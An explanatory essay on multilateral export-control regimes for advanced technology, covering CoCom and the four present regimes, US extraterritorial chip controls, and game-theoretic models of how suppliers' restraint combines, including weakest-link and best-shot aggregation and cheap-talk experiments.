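# Membership and enforcement in multilateral export-control regimes for advanced technology

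## What export-control regimes are and what they ask of their members

An export-control regime is an arrangement among governments to restrict exports of listed goods and technology, with each government applying the restrictions under its own licensing law. Western governments ran the best-known one, CoCom, against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Four others operate today, covering nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms and the industrial goods used to make them. None of the five has been based on a treaty. Their members are mostly suppliers, meaning countries whose firms can sell the controlled technology or a close substitute. The target is the country or buyer to which the members want to deny the technology.

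### Licences, lists and re-exports

National licensing offices do nearly all the daily work. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item abroad applies to its own government for an export licence, a permit for a particular sale or series of sales. The firm states what the item is, who will receive it and how the buyer intends to use it. Officials approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

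Whether a firm needs a licence depends first on the control list, which catalogues goods, software and know-how, usually by measurable performance. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), for example, covers any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to the MTCR, member governments start from a strong presumption that they will refuse licences for these. Such thresholds let the rest of the trade go through without paperwork.

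Dual-use goods are civilian items that also have military uses, which makes them awkward to control. A machine tool that cuts propellers for ferries can also cut them for submarines. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3 percent of all goods exported from the Union, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Refusals can be rare even for sensitive goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate nuclear export controls, describes restriction as the exception in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), and reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection.

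Control lists lag behind technology because they are slow to change. Brockmann (2019), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* that regime members often take two to four years to agree on a change to a list, and each member must then write it into law. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed adding to the EU list, among other items, some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits on silicon. The update followed decisions that three of the regimes had taken in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU did not publish it until 19 November 2026, according to AEB's notice for exporters, *Check your material master*. Governments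 cover this gap with catch-all controls, which let them require a licence for an unlisted item when they have reason to think the buyer wants it for a weapons programme.

Re-export is the onward sale of a controlled item from the country that first bought it to another. Refusing to sell to a target country achieves little if a trader in a third country can buy the same machine and ship it on. Exporting governments therefore attach conditions to the first sale. For the most sensitive nuclear items, including enrichment technology and material usable in weapons, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group require the receiving government to promise not to pass the item to a third government without the original exporter's consent.

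### Why one country's refusal fails if another sells

A licensing office can stop its own country's firms from selling to a target, but it cannot stop the target from buying elsewhere. If a second supplier offers a machine that does the same job, the target still gets its machine, and the first supplier loses the order to a foreign competitor, which can use the revenue to develop its next model. The country that refused is then worse off than if it had allowed the sale.

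Brockmann notes that in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, an item's availability from non-member countries counts as a reason against controlling it. China's growing abilities in new technologies make that reason apply more often. Common lists also have a commercial use. In slides for a 2026 conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) said that harmonised lists and conditions create "a level playing field" among sellers. A government finds it easier to block its own exporters' sales when it expects other governments to refuse the same customer.

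Export controls can fail when a supplier doesn't take part. If three countries make a machine tool good enough for quiet submarine propellers, and only two of them agree to stop selling it to a hostile navy, the navy could still buy it from the third.

Free-riding is benefiting from the security that others' restraint provides without exercising the same restraint. If the third country stays out of the agreement and keeps selling other useful equipment to that navy, it breaks no promise, and its own ships are still a little safer because the other two countries have given up their sales.

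A member defects when it allows sales it has agreed to restrict, whether openly, by granting licences too freely, or by failing to check what its firms ship. CoCom's most famous breach came to light in 1987. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno recount in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that American analysts noticed Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery against CoCom's rules. Japan and Norway were both members.

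Undercutting is selling to a buyer whom another supplier has refused. Non-members can do it freely, and in many cases members can too, because their promises not to are weaker than they sound. Under the MTCR's "no-undercut" policy, a government consults the member that reported refusing to export a listed item before it considers exporting that item itself. The stated policy requires only consultation, although Brockmann takes such policies to commit members to refuse as well in most cases. In Wassenaar, a member that approves such a sale only has to inform the government that refused it. These rules depend on governments reporting their refusals, and Brockmann found that they often withhold information they think is too sensitive for some fellow members to see.

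### CoCom and the four present regimes

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, at the start of the Cold War. It never had treaty status. Lind and Mastanduno describe it as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate the lists of controlled goods, which covered computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment as well as arms and nuclear goods. A related body, ChinCom, applied controls to China. CoCom's members included Japan and all of NATO except Iceland, and membership peaked at 17 after Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. Any member could block a change to the lists or an exception to them, so a government that wanted to sell a listed item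 to the Soviet Union had to persuade the others.

The present regimes began with specific fears about proliferation, the spread of weapons to countries that did not have them. India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could use technology supplied for peaceful purposes to build a bomb. The next year, seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators traced much of the material to ordinary international trade. The seven largest industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987.

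Wassenaar, by contrast, replaced CoCom. With the Soviet Union gone, CoCom's members decided in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept its lists in force nationally while they negotiated the new arrangement, and they invited their former targets to join. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined in 1995, and the arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 members.

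The table compares the five regimes. The current membership figures come from the groups themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave its number in May 2026 and the Australia Group (2026) in June, and the other two figures are on the MTCR's public pages and in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. The entries for Russia and China follow *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

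| Regime | Began | Members | Decision rule | Names a target? | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949 (ended 1994) | 17 at its largest | Consensus | Yes: the Soviet bloc and China | Target | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Consensus | No | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Consensus | No | Outside | Outside |
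| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | Consensus | No | Member | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Consensus | No | Member | Outside |

Accounts differ by a year on two of the dates: Brockmann has CoCom starting in 1950 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1974.

Consensus covers fewer decisions in the present regimes than it did in CoCom. In all four, members must agree unanimously on what to list and whom to admit, but they do not vote on sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each state alone decides whether to allow or deny its own transfers. A Wassenaar member can therefore accept that a machine is sensitive, put it on its national list, require a licence for it, and then grant the licence for a destination that every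 other member would refuse.

Members' commitments are mostly administrative. They write the common list into national law, run a licensing system, and exchange information about refusals and suspicious buyers. Wassenaar members also report certain sales and refusals to each other every six months. Under the criteria in the Australia Group's *Membership*, a country must also have legal penalties for violators and be willing to use them. Flat prohibitions are rare. The MTCR guidelines contain only one, on exporting factories for the largest missiles. MTCR members have no common procedure for verifying compliance, and if one government doubts another's conduct, the two discuss it directly.

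### Chip controls outside Wassenaar, and American rules that reach abroad

Wassenaar is the regime whose scope best fits controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Its dual-use list has a category for electronics and already includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. But listing a machine does not oblige any member to keep it from a particular country. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states", and its members have never agreed to treat China as a target. Russia is a member and has a veto, and Lind and Mastanduno report that it has obstructed updates to the lists as its relations with the West have worsened.

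When the United States set out in 2022 to keep advanced chips and the means of making them from China, it acted under its own law and then pressed a few other suppliers, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands, to match it. The Wassenaar Arrangement still functioned, and some of the chipmaking items in the EU's 2026 update came through it, but the controls aimed at China were developed outside it.

American law gave Washington more leverage in those talks. An extraterritorial control is a rule that requires a country's licence for foreign-made goods because they contain its technology or were made with it. The United States has two main ones, and both can require a foreign firm to get an American licence for a sale that takes place entirely outside the United States.

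Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if American parts or software that would themselves need a licence for the destination make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent. The threshold is 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, and for certain sensitive items any American content is enough.

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a foreign item with no American parts if a firm made the item directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain products, destinations or buyers. The United States used one against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2020 and wrote others for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment starting in 2022.

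Suppose a firm outside the United States builds a $10 million inspection machine for a chip plant in China. If controlled American components make up $3 million of the machine's value, or 30 percent, the firm needs an American licence as well as any that its own government requires. If it redesigns the machine to cut those components to $1 million, or 10 percent, the de minimis rule no longer requires the American licence. The firm still needs one, however, if it makes the machine with American technology covered by the foreign direct product rule and the buyer or destination also falls within that rule.

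These rules let one government restrict sales that another would have allowed, which is why the United States uses them and its allies resent them. During the CoCom era, according to Lind and Mastanduno, American frustration with the allies' enforcement led to such controls on allied firms and to political crises within the alliances. The rules work only on suppliers that still depend on American technology, and each use gives foreign firms another reason to get their parts and software elsewhere.

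## Working out how the suppliers' restraint combines

Denial of a technology is a public good in the economic sense. It benefits every country the target might threaten, including those that gave up no sales, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, observe that a supplier group also resembles a cartel, whose members can each gain by cheating. The damage from cheating depends on the item. One small exporter can defeat everyone else's restraint on some items, while a single government can deny the target others without any help. Officials designing a regime should determine which kind of item they are controlling before they decide which governments to invite.

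### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good simply add up, as donations to a lighthouse fund do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that two other rules matter in practice. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ stand for what each of n contributors provides, and X for the amount that all of them end up enjoying, the three rules are:

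- Additive: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrates the minimum with a low island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody, so any extra height elsewhere is wasted. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the maximum with a city that has several walls, of which only the highest matters.

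Suppose three suppliers each have a score for restraint towards a target, from 0 (sells it everything) to 10 (sells it nothing). Two score 9 and the third scores 2. Their combined restraint is 20 if the scores are added, 2 if only the lowest counts, and 9 if only the highest counts.

Many real cases fall between these. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution has the largest effect on the outcome but larger ones still affect it. In one of their numerical examples, one country's first unit of effort gives each of two countries a benefit of 2. A second unit raises that benefit to 3 if the same country provides it, and to 4 if the other country does.

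Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range:

X = (b₁x₁^ρ + b₂x₂^ρ + … + bₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The b's are weights, and ρ (rho) controls how far one contributor's effort can make up for another's lack of it. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. Lowering ρ gives the smaller contributions more influence, until in the limit only the minimum counts, while raising it above 1 moves the result towards the maximum. With weights of one third each and ρ = −1, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, restraint levels of 9, 9 and 2 combine to 3 ÷ (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/2), or about 4.15.

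The table shows what one more unit of restraint achieves, depending on who provides it. The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Restraint of 9, 9, 2 | One more unit from a supplier at 9 | One more unit from the supplier at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker-link (ρ = −1) | 4.15 | 4.22 | 5.40 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

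If restraint is additive, members may as well ask whichever supplier can most easily provide the extra unit. If it is weakest-link, only the lax supplier is worth persuading, because extra restraint from the two strict ones adds nothing. In the weaker-link row, an extra unit from the lax supplier does about nineteen times as much good as one from a strict supplier, while under best-shot it does no good.

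Weaker-link items need one further check, on what happens if a supplier exercises no restraint at all. If ρ is negative, a single zero brings the total to zero, however strict the other suppliers are. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the holdout lowers the total, but the others' restraint still has some effect. Officials would want to know which case applies before they commit much effort to the other suppliers.

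Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods suffer less from underprovision than additive ones, and that best-shot goods suffer more. An islander who skimps on the dyke floods too, so there is little to gain from free-riding when everyone else has built high. But in later experiments, according to *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), people usually end up with too little protection, because each expects somebody else to build low and then sees no point in building high. Cornes and Hartley likewise report that the experimental evidence does not support Hirshleifer's prediction. Exporters also face a temptation that the islanders don't, since a supplier that lowers its restraint earns money from the sale.

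Brooks raises a different objection in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. An islander who distrusts the neighbours can build a dyke around their own land. On a square island split between two owners, that takes three lengths of dyke instead of two, which costs more but keeps the water out whatever the other owner does. Governments often have a similar option. A navy that can't stop a rival from buying machine tools for quiet propellers can spend more on sonar. Such spending limits what a government loses when a regime fails, so it also limits what the government will give up to hold the regime together.

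### Why a maximum of harm is a minimum of restraint

García-Alonso and Hartley (1999), in *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, applied these rules to exports of dual-use goods. They measured the military capability that each country exports and asked how those exports combine to make the exporting countries less safe. They considered the sum, the maximum and the general formula with ρ, and thought the maximum fitted controls that list goods by performance. Their example was the American restriction on exporting high-performance computers to about 50 countries, including Russia, China and Israel. Having many computers that can't simulate a nuclear experiment is not equivalent to having one that can. On this view, the harm equals the highest quality that anyone sells, and an exporter selling something worse adds nothing.

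They describe this rule as close to best-shot because it takes a maximum. But the maximum is of the harm, whereas a regime's members contribute restraint, so in the model one lax supplier is enough to undermine the controls. Anyone designing a regime should be careful with the label, because best-shot goods need only one strong contributor, and a reader could easily conclude that one strict supplier is enough to keep everyone safe.

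A little algebra converts one into the other. Let Q be the quality of the best version that the suppliers could sell, and qᵢ the quality that supplier i actually sells to the target. Supplier i's restraint is the difference, rᵢ = Q − qᵢ. Then:

denial = Q − max(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

If Q is 10, three suppliers with restraint of 9, 9 and 2 sell qualities of 1, 1 and 8. The target buys the 8, so denial is 2, the same answer as on Hirshleifer's island. García-Alonso and Hartley make the same point, noting that one country's failure to restrict does as much damage as a failure by every country.

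The formula also covers suppliers that can't make the best version. Suppose an outsider's best machine rates 4 and the outsider will sell it to anyone. The target can then always get a 4, so members who refuse to sell machines rated 4 or below lose business without restricting the target. Their restraint only has an effect between 4 and 10. The target's own factories also count as a supplier that never refuses. A control list's performance threshold should therefore be just above the best the target can get elsewhere, and should rise as that improves. Because the regimes take so long to change their lists, the threshold will often be too low, and some members will pay compliance costs that add no security.

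A simple maximum leaves out how many buyers obtain the item. García-Alonso and Hartley considered India and Pakistan, and found no clear answer to whether it would be worse for the exporters if one country had high-performance computers or if both did. Selling to both spreads the capability further. But selling to India alone could upset the balance between the two countries, and it would raise the price Pakistan was willing to pay, making the next sale more tempting.

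### Substitutes and complements

Denial is weakest-link in this model because the suppliers sell substitutes, and the target needs only one of them. Suppose instead that each supplier makes a different part of a single product, and that the target needs every part. If the finished product is only as good as its worst part, the target ends up with the minimum of the qualities on sale, and the formula turns over:

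denial = Q − min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The combined restraint of the suppliers who scored 9, 9 and 2 is now 9 instead of 2. Either of the two strict suppliers could have achieved this alone, and the third supplier's laxity does not reduce it.

The difference is just as large when sales are all-or-nothing. Suppose three governments each refuse a given customer 90 percent of the time, independently of one another. If their firms sell substitutes, the customer goes without only when all three refuse, which happens 73 percent of the time. With ten sellers instead of three, that falls to 35 percent. If the three governments' firms sell complementary parts, a single refusal is enough to deny the customer, and at least one government refuses 99.9 percent of the time.

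Varian reaches a similar conclusion about numbers through a different argument. When participants face different costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the participant with the highest cost determines the system's reliability and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. For export controls, the relevant number is how many capable suppliers exist, including those outside the regime.

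Advanced chipmaking depends on many complementary suppliers. War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, describes how the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which depends on two German firms, Trumpf for light sources and Zeiss for optics. Chip design software is overwhelmingly American, and specialty chemicals come from Japan. Chipmaking requires all of these suppliers, so on the face of it, any one of several governments could prevent a target from building an equivalent of TSMC.

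In practice a supplier of parts has trouble using that power selectively. If Germany stopped Zeiss from delivering optics to ASML, ASML would have no new machines to sell to anybody, including Germany's allies. A government that controls a part needs a say over where the finished machine goes if it wants to deny the machine to one target. American extraterritorial controls give Washington that say. A government without such rules, or without a re-export condition that it can enforce, can only block the machine for every buyer.

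Most industries mix the two patterns. A chip plant needs many kinds of machine, which are complements, and several firms may make each kind, which makes those firms' products substitutes. Denial at any one step in the process is then the minimum across that step's suppliers, and denial of the finished chip is the maximum across the steps:

denial = max over steps of (min over the suppliers at each step)

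Suppose only one country can supply the lithography machine, with restraint of 9, while three countries sell machines for depositing thin layers of material, with restraint of 9, 9 and 2. Controls on deposition alone achieve a denial level of 2, because the target can buy from the least restrained supplier. For the whole plant, the level is 9, because the target can't finish a chip without lithography. Members could leave deposition uncontrolled without reducing that level, at least as long as no other country can supply the lithography machine.

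That last condition is a reason to control more than one step. If the target learns to make its own lithography machine, restraint at that step stops mattering, and members who control no other step are left with no effective control. Members also have to decide who bears the cost. As Varian summarises Hirshleifer's results, efficient provision of a best-shot good generally involves only the contributors with the lowest costs, so the members would do best to ask the government whose exporters lose least by refusing. But every other government that could block the product benefits from leaving the job to that one, and it may well prefer to leave it to them. Hirshleifer's finding that best-shot goods suffer the worst underprovision applies here, so even if several governments could stop a target, it is possible that none will.

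### When quantity matters as well

García-Alonso and Hartley went further than preferring a maximum, concluding that quality alone is a good index of military capability for governments interested in export controls. How well that holds depends a good deal on the product.

It fits extreme ultraviolet lithography reasonably well. A manufacturer can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps add cost and defects, and adding more older machines doesn't provide the capability of a new one. The number of new machines still matters once the target has one, because each can print only so many wafers a day. A single machine might let the target study the design, learn the process and make a small run of chips for its armed forces, but supplying a large commercial industry would take many more. One smuggled machine is therefore a much more serious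 problem if the members fear military prototypes or reverse engineering than if they fear mass production.

The claim doesn't hold for AI chips. Developers train large models by dividing the computation among thousands of chips, so they need enough total computing capacity, which is the number of chips times the speed of each times the days they run. A job that takes 50,000 chips 100 days would take 20,000 of the same chips about 250 days. If a regime's members are withholding a million chips and smugglers get 20,000 of them through, the target has 2 percent of what it would otherwise have bought. That smuggling is worth preventing, but the controls still block the other 98 percent. The same number of smuggled items would have defeated a control on something the target needed to obtain only once.

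Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so 20,000 chips in one building with fast connections are more useful for training than 20,000 scattered among forty warehouses. The scattered chips are almost as good for running a finished model that answers many separate users.

The first American controls on these chips set a quality threshold, which is a problem when buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. After the rules of October 2022, as The Republic of Agora (2025) recounts, the American chip designer Nvidia continued to provide Chinese customers with slightly weaker chips. The US Department of Commerce judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 the United States extended the controls to a much larger set of chips and chipmaking equipment. If a permitted chip does four fifths of the work of a banned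 one, a buyer can replace four banned chips with five permitted ones. Members therefore have to limit the total quantity, or set the threshold so low that buying enough weaker chips becomes too expensive or too slow. García-Alonso and Hartley allowed for this in principle, since they treated the sum as a rationale for controls on quantity when the products are alike.

Contributions to an additive good can also have unequal weights. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, mention acid rain, where the wind affects how much each country's emissions matter. For AI chips, the natural weight is how much computing power a supplier could sell to the target. A country with 2 percent of the world's capacity can undo about 2 percent of the denial, and members can tolerate its absence for a while. How long depends on how quickly it can expand,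 and selling to a target that nobody else will serve is a good way to fund expansion.

### Classifying an item, and noticing when it changes

Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, applied the rules to curbing weapon proliferation, among other problems, and argued that the choice of rule can profoundly change the appropriate policy. The table below assigns a rule to each of four issues that a regime covering advanced chips would have to address.

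| Item | How restraint or effort combines | Where more of it helps most | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with one maker and essential parts from several countries | Best-shot | The government that can block the sale at least cost | A second maker turns it into a weakest-link item |
| Tool with several makers | Weakest-link, or weaker-link if the laxest makers are short of capacity | The laxest supplier with a good enough product | A shared part from a single country turns it into a best-shot item |
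| AI chips | Additive, weighted by capacity | The largest leak that members can close cheaply | A task that only the best chip can do makes it weakest-link |
| Intelligence on diversion | Best-shot for a single discovery | The agency with the best access | Members that stop sharing what they find |

Choosing between the top two rows is difficult because market-share figures show who sells a tool now, while the weakest-link rule depends on who could sell it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives EV Group of Austria 83 percent of the market for tools that align and bond wafers, and SUSS MicroTec of Germany 13 percent. If the German tool is good enough for the target's purpose, Austria's refusal achieves little unless Germany refuses too. An analyst should also check the firms that make the remaining 4 percent. The same source puts the American company Applied Materials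 at 90 percent of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers briefly during manufacture. Whether that makes the United States a sole source depends on who makes the other 10 percent and whether their tools would serve the target's purpose.

The weakest-link rule can apply less strictly when suppliers have limited capacity. A firm with 13 percent of the market can't quickly replace all of its larger rival's sales, but it may not need to, since a single target might want only a few dozen machines. If the target wants hundreds, the larger supplier's restraint still delays it, and the tool is closer to a weaker-link item.

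A part that competing tools share can work in the members' favour, and extraterritorial controls rely on such shared complements. If the Austrian and German tools both needed a component that only American firms made, and American law covered the finished tools, the United States could block either sale by itself.

Intelligence on diversion, the covert rerouting of controlled goods to a target, combines differently from restraint in supplying the goods. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, treat intelligence agencies hunting terrorists as a best-shot case, because one agency is enough to uncover a plot. One agency can likewise identify a front company that is buying chips for a prohibited customer. The others benefit only if that agency tells them, and governments in the present regimes often withhold sensitive information. When agencies each see a few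 shipments from a large smuggling network, their knowledge is closer to additive.

Arce and Sandler class treaty verification as better-shot, meaning that the largest contribution has the most effect but smaller ones still help. They class treaty enforcement, such as efforts against the smuggling of endangered species, as weaker-link, where the smallest contribution has the most effect. A regime can therefore rely heavily on its best-informed member to find a diversion route and still fail to close it if the country it passes through won't act. Arce and Sandler also class the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation as better-shot. That seems right for diplomacy and inspections, where a powerful government can accomplish a lot by itself, but wrong for withholding nuclear equipment that several countries can sell.

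Members have most reason to watch for a new foreign substitute. A tool with one maker becomes a weakest-link item as soon as a second maker offers something comparable, and if the second maker is in the target country, diplomacy will not get it to refuse to sell. Until a comparable tool exists, an inferior substitute means that the controls deny the target only the difference in quality between the substitute and the best tool. Members can narrow their controls to that gap and keep some of the benefit, but the controls give the target a reason to close it. Another article in War on the Rocks examined the confrontation of 2025, in which the United States and China threatened each other's supplies of chips and rare earths. It judged such choke points by criteria that included durability and replaceability, and concluded that the American hold on semiconductors would have a deeper effect and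 last longer than China's hold on rare earths.

Items also move between classes because the regime adds to its list. Lind and Mastanduno argue from CoCom's history that even a short list grows, and that this growth creates enforcement problems that encourage suppliers to defect. The aggregation rules may partly explain why. Governments that want quick results will start with products that have one or two makers, because few others have to agree. Later additions are likely to have more makers, some of them in countries that care less about the target, and controlling each of those products requires restraint from every capable seller.

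## Estimating each supplier's reasons to restrict, free-ride or defect

When one lax seller can undo everyone else's restraint, each government has to guess what the others will do before it gives up any sales. García-Alonso and Hartley modelled this problem as a game between two exporting governments. Their model explains how governments that all fear a target can still end up selling to it. Officials can also use the model to identify what they need to find out about a supplier before relying on that supplier.

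### Profit against security

Two countries each have one firm that makes a dual-use product. Both firms have developed a better version, so the research money has already been spent. Each government either restricts its firm to exporting the older version or lets it export the better one. Buyers care about quality but don't regard the two firms' products as identical, so a firm that exports the older version keeps some customers.

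Each government wants to maximise

W = π − φ × max(q₁, q₂)

where π is its own firm's profit and q₁ and q₂ are the qualities that the two firms export. The Greek letter φ (phi) measures the government's concern for security. If φ is zero, the government wants whatever its firm wants. Only the highest exported quality enters the formula, so restraint is a weakest-link good here.

Suppose the better version has a quality of 2 and the older one a quality of 1. A firm earns 10 if both governments restrict exports, 12 if both allow them, 16 if only it sells the better version, and 6 if only its rival does. These numbers satisfy the model's assumptions that a firm gains from its own quality, loses from its rival's, and earns at least as much when both sell the better version as when neither does. The last three columns give the government's welfare at three levels of concern.

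| Outcome for this government | Profit | Highest quality sold | φ = 1 | φ = 4 | φ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| It alone exports | 16 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Both export | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 | −4 |
| It alone restricts | 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −10 |

If the other government restricts, this one does better to restrict as well when 10 − φ is greater than 16 − 2φ, which requires φ to be above 6. In general the threshold is

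φ* = (profit as sole exporter − profit when both restrict) ÷ (better quality − older quality)

A lower threshold decides whether the government would like a joint agreement at all. It prefers joint restraint to joint export when 10 − φ is greater than 12 − 2φ, so when φ is above 2:

φ** = (profit when both export − profit when both restrict) ÷ (better quality − older quality)

The second threshold is lower because a firm earns less when its rival also sells the better version. A government with φ between 2 and 6 would therefore welcome an agreement and then want to break it. A government with φ below 2 would prefer no agreement.

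In this model, a government never gains by restricting if the other government exports, however large φ is. The target gets quality 2 anyway, so the government that restricts only loses a profit of 6.

### A concerned government still needs confidence in the others

At φ = 8, each government prefers to restrict if the other restricts and to export if the other exports. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint export, in which neither government would gain by changing only its own choice. Each government receives 2 under joint restraint and −4 under joint export. Both prefer joint restraint, but they will both export if each expects the other to do so.

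With these numbers, restricting reduces a government's profit by 6 whatever the other does: from 16 to 10 if the other restricts, and from 12 to 6 if it exports. The security gain of φ comes only if both restrict. If p is the probability that the other restricts, restricting is worthwhile when pφ is greater than 6. This requires p to exceed 75 percent at φ = 8 and 50 percent at φ = 12. So at φ = 8, a government that prefers joint restraint, and would restrict if it were sure that its partner would too, still exports if it is only 60 percent sure.

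More suppliers make this harder, because all of them must restrict for the target to go without. Assuming the other suppliers decide independently and the payoffs stay the same, a government at φ = 8 facing four others must be about 93 percent sure that each will restrict, since 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. With nine others, the figure is 97 percent. García-Alonso and Hartley also expect additional exporters to reduce the chance of restraint, and note that the extra competition would also change profits.

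The independence assumption matters a good deal. If the four others will all follow the same powerful ally, the government has only one decision to predict, and 75 percent confidence in that ally might be enough. That is one reason a regime with a recognised leader could hold together with more members than a group of equals could.

### When selling pays whatever the others do

At φ = 4, a government gets 8 as the sole exporter, 6 from joint restraint, 4 from joint export and −2 from restricting alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by exporting whatever the other does, yet both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. Even a government certain of its partner's restraint gains 2 by exporting. Sustaining joint restraint therefore requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect that the partner will retaliate in later rounds.

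One supplier of this kind can lead the rest to export too. García-Alonso and Hartley note that if only one of the two governments is concerned enough to restrict, neither will. If one government has φ = 8 and the other has φ = 4, the second exports in any case, so the first exports too and gets −4 instead of the 2 it would get under joint restraint. The less concerned government would also do better under joint restraint, with 6 instead of 4, so both could gain from an agreement to restrict.

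The temptation in this game is purely commercial. A government that exports while its rival restricts takes the rival's customers, but it can't free-ride on the rival's restraint for security, because the target now has the better version. With additive goods such as AI chips, it can. Suppose profits are the same and each country's exports account for half of the extra harm. A government's own restraint is then worth φ/2 to it whatever the other does, and still costs 6. It restricts if φ is above 12 and exports if φ is below 12, regardless of its confidence in the other government. At φ = 8, a government that would have restricted a weakest-link item, given enough assurance, now faces a prisoner's dilemma. It can sell its own chips and still get half the benefit of denial while the other country forgoes its sales.

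So the same government might need only reassurance about one item on a control list and a reward or penalty for another.

García-Alonso and Hartley also analyzed a version in which governments choose how much to export instead of making an all-or-nothing decision, and both kinds of game appear again. Several equilibria can exist only if, near one of them, each government responds to an extra unit of the other's exports by exporting more than one extra unit itself. If there is a single equilibrium, both governments export more than they would have chosen jointly.

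### Why a promise may be worth little

Two governments at φ = 8 may not be able to secure restraint just by promising it, even though neither would have a reason to break its word if each believed the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the general argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and García-Alonso and Hartley apply it to exporters. A government that secretly plans to export gets 0 if the other restricts and −4 if it doesn't. A government that honestly plans to restrict gets 2 if the other restricts and −10 if it doesn't. Both want the other side to restrict, so both will promise restraint, and the promise doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

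Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested whether announcing intentions helps players coordinate. In Manchester, 160 people each played ten rounds against different partners. In both versions of the game, players earned 1,000 points each if both took a risky option, while a player who took it alone got nothing. The safe option paid 800 in the first version whatever the partner did. In the second, it paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so a player who intended to play safe had a reason to mislead the partner. When players could announce their intentions beforehand, both took the risk 70 percent of the time in the first version but only 18.5 percent in the second. Without announcements, the figures were 2 and 5.5 percent. In the second version, players who had promised to take the risk, and whose partners had promised the same, broke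 their promise more than half the time.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found much more trust in games with the same incentive to mislead. In his Barcelona sessions, only one player in each pair sent a written message before either made a choice. Both players took the risk 86 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 percent without messages. The effect largely disappeared when senders had to commit to a choice before writing the message. Messages also failed in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate but only about 10 percent of all choices were cooperative.

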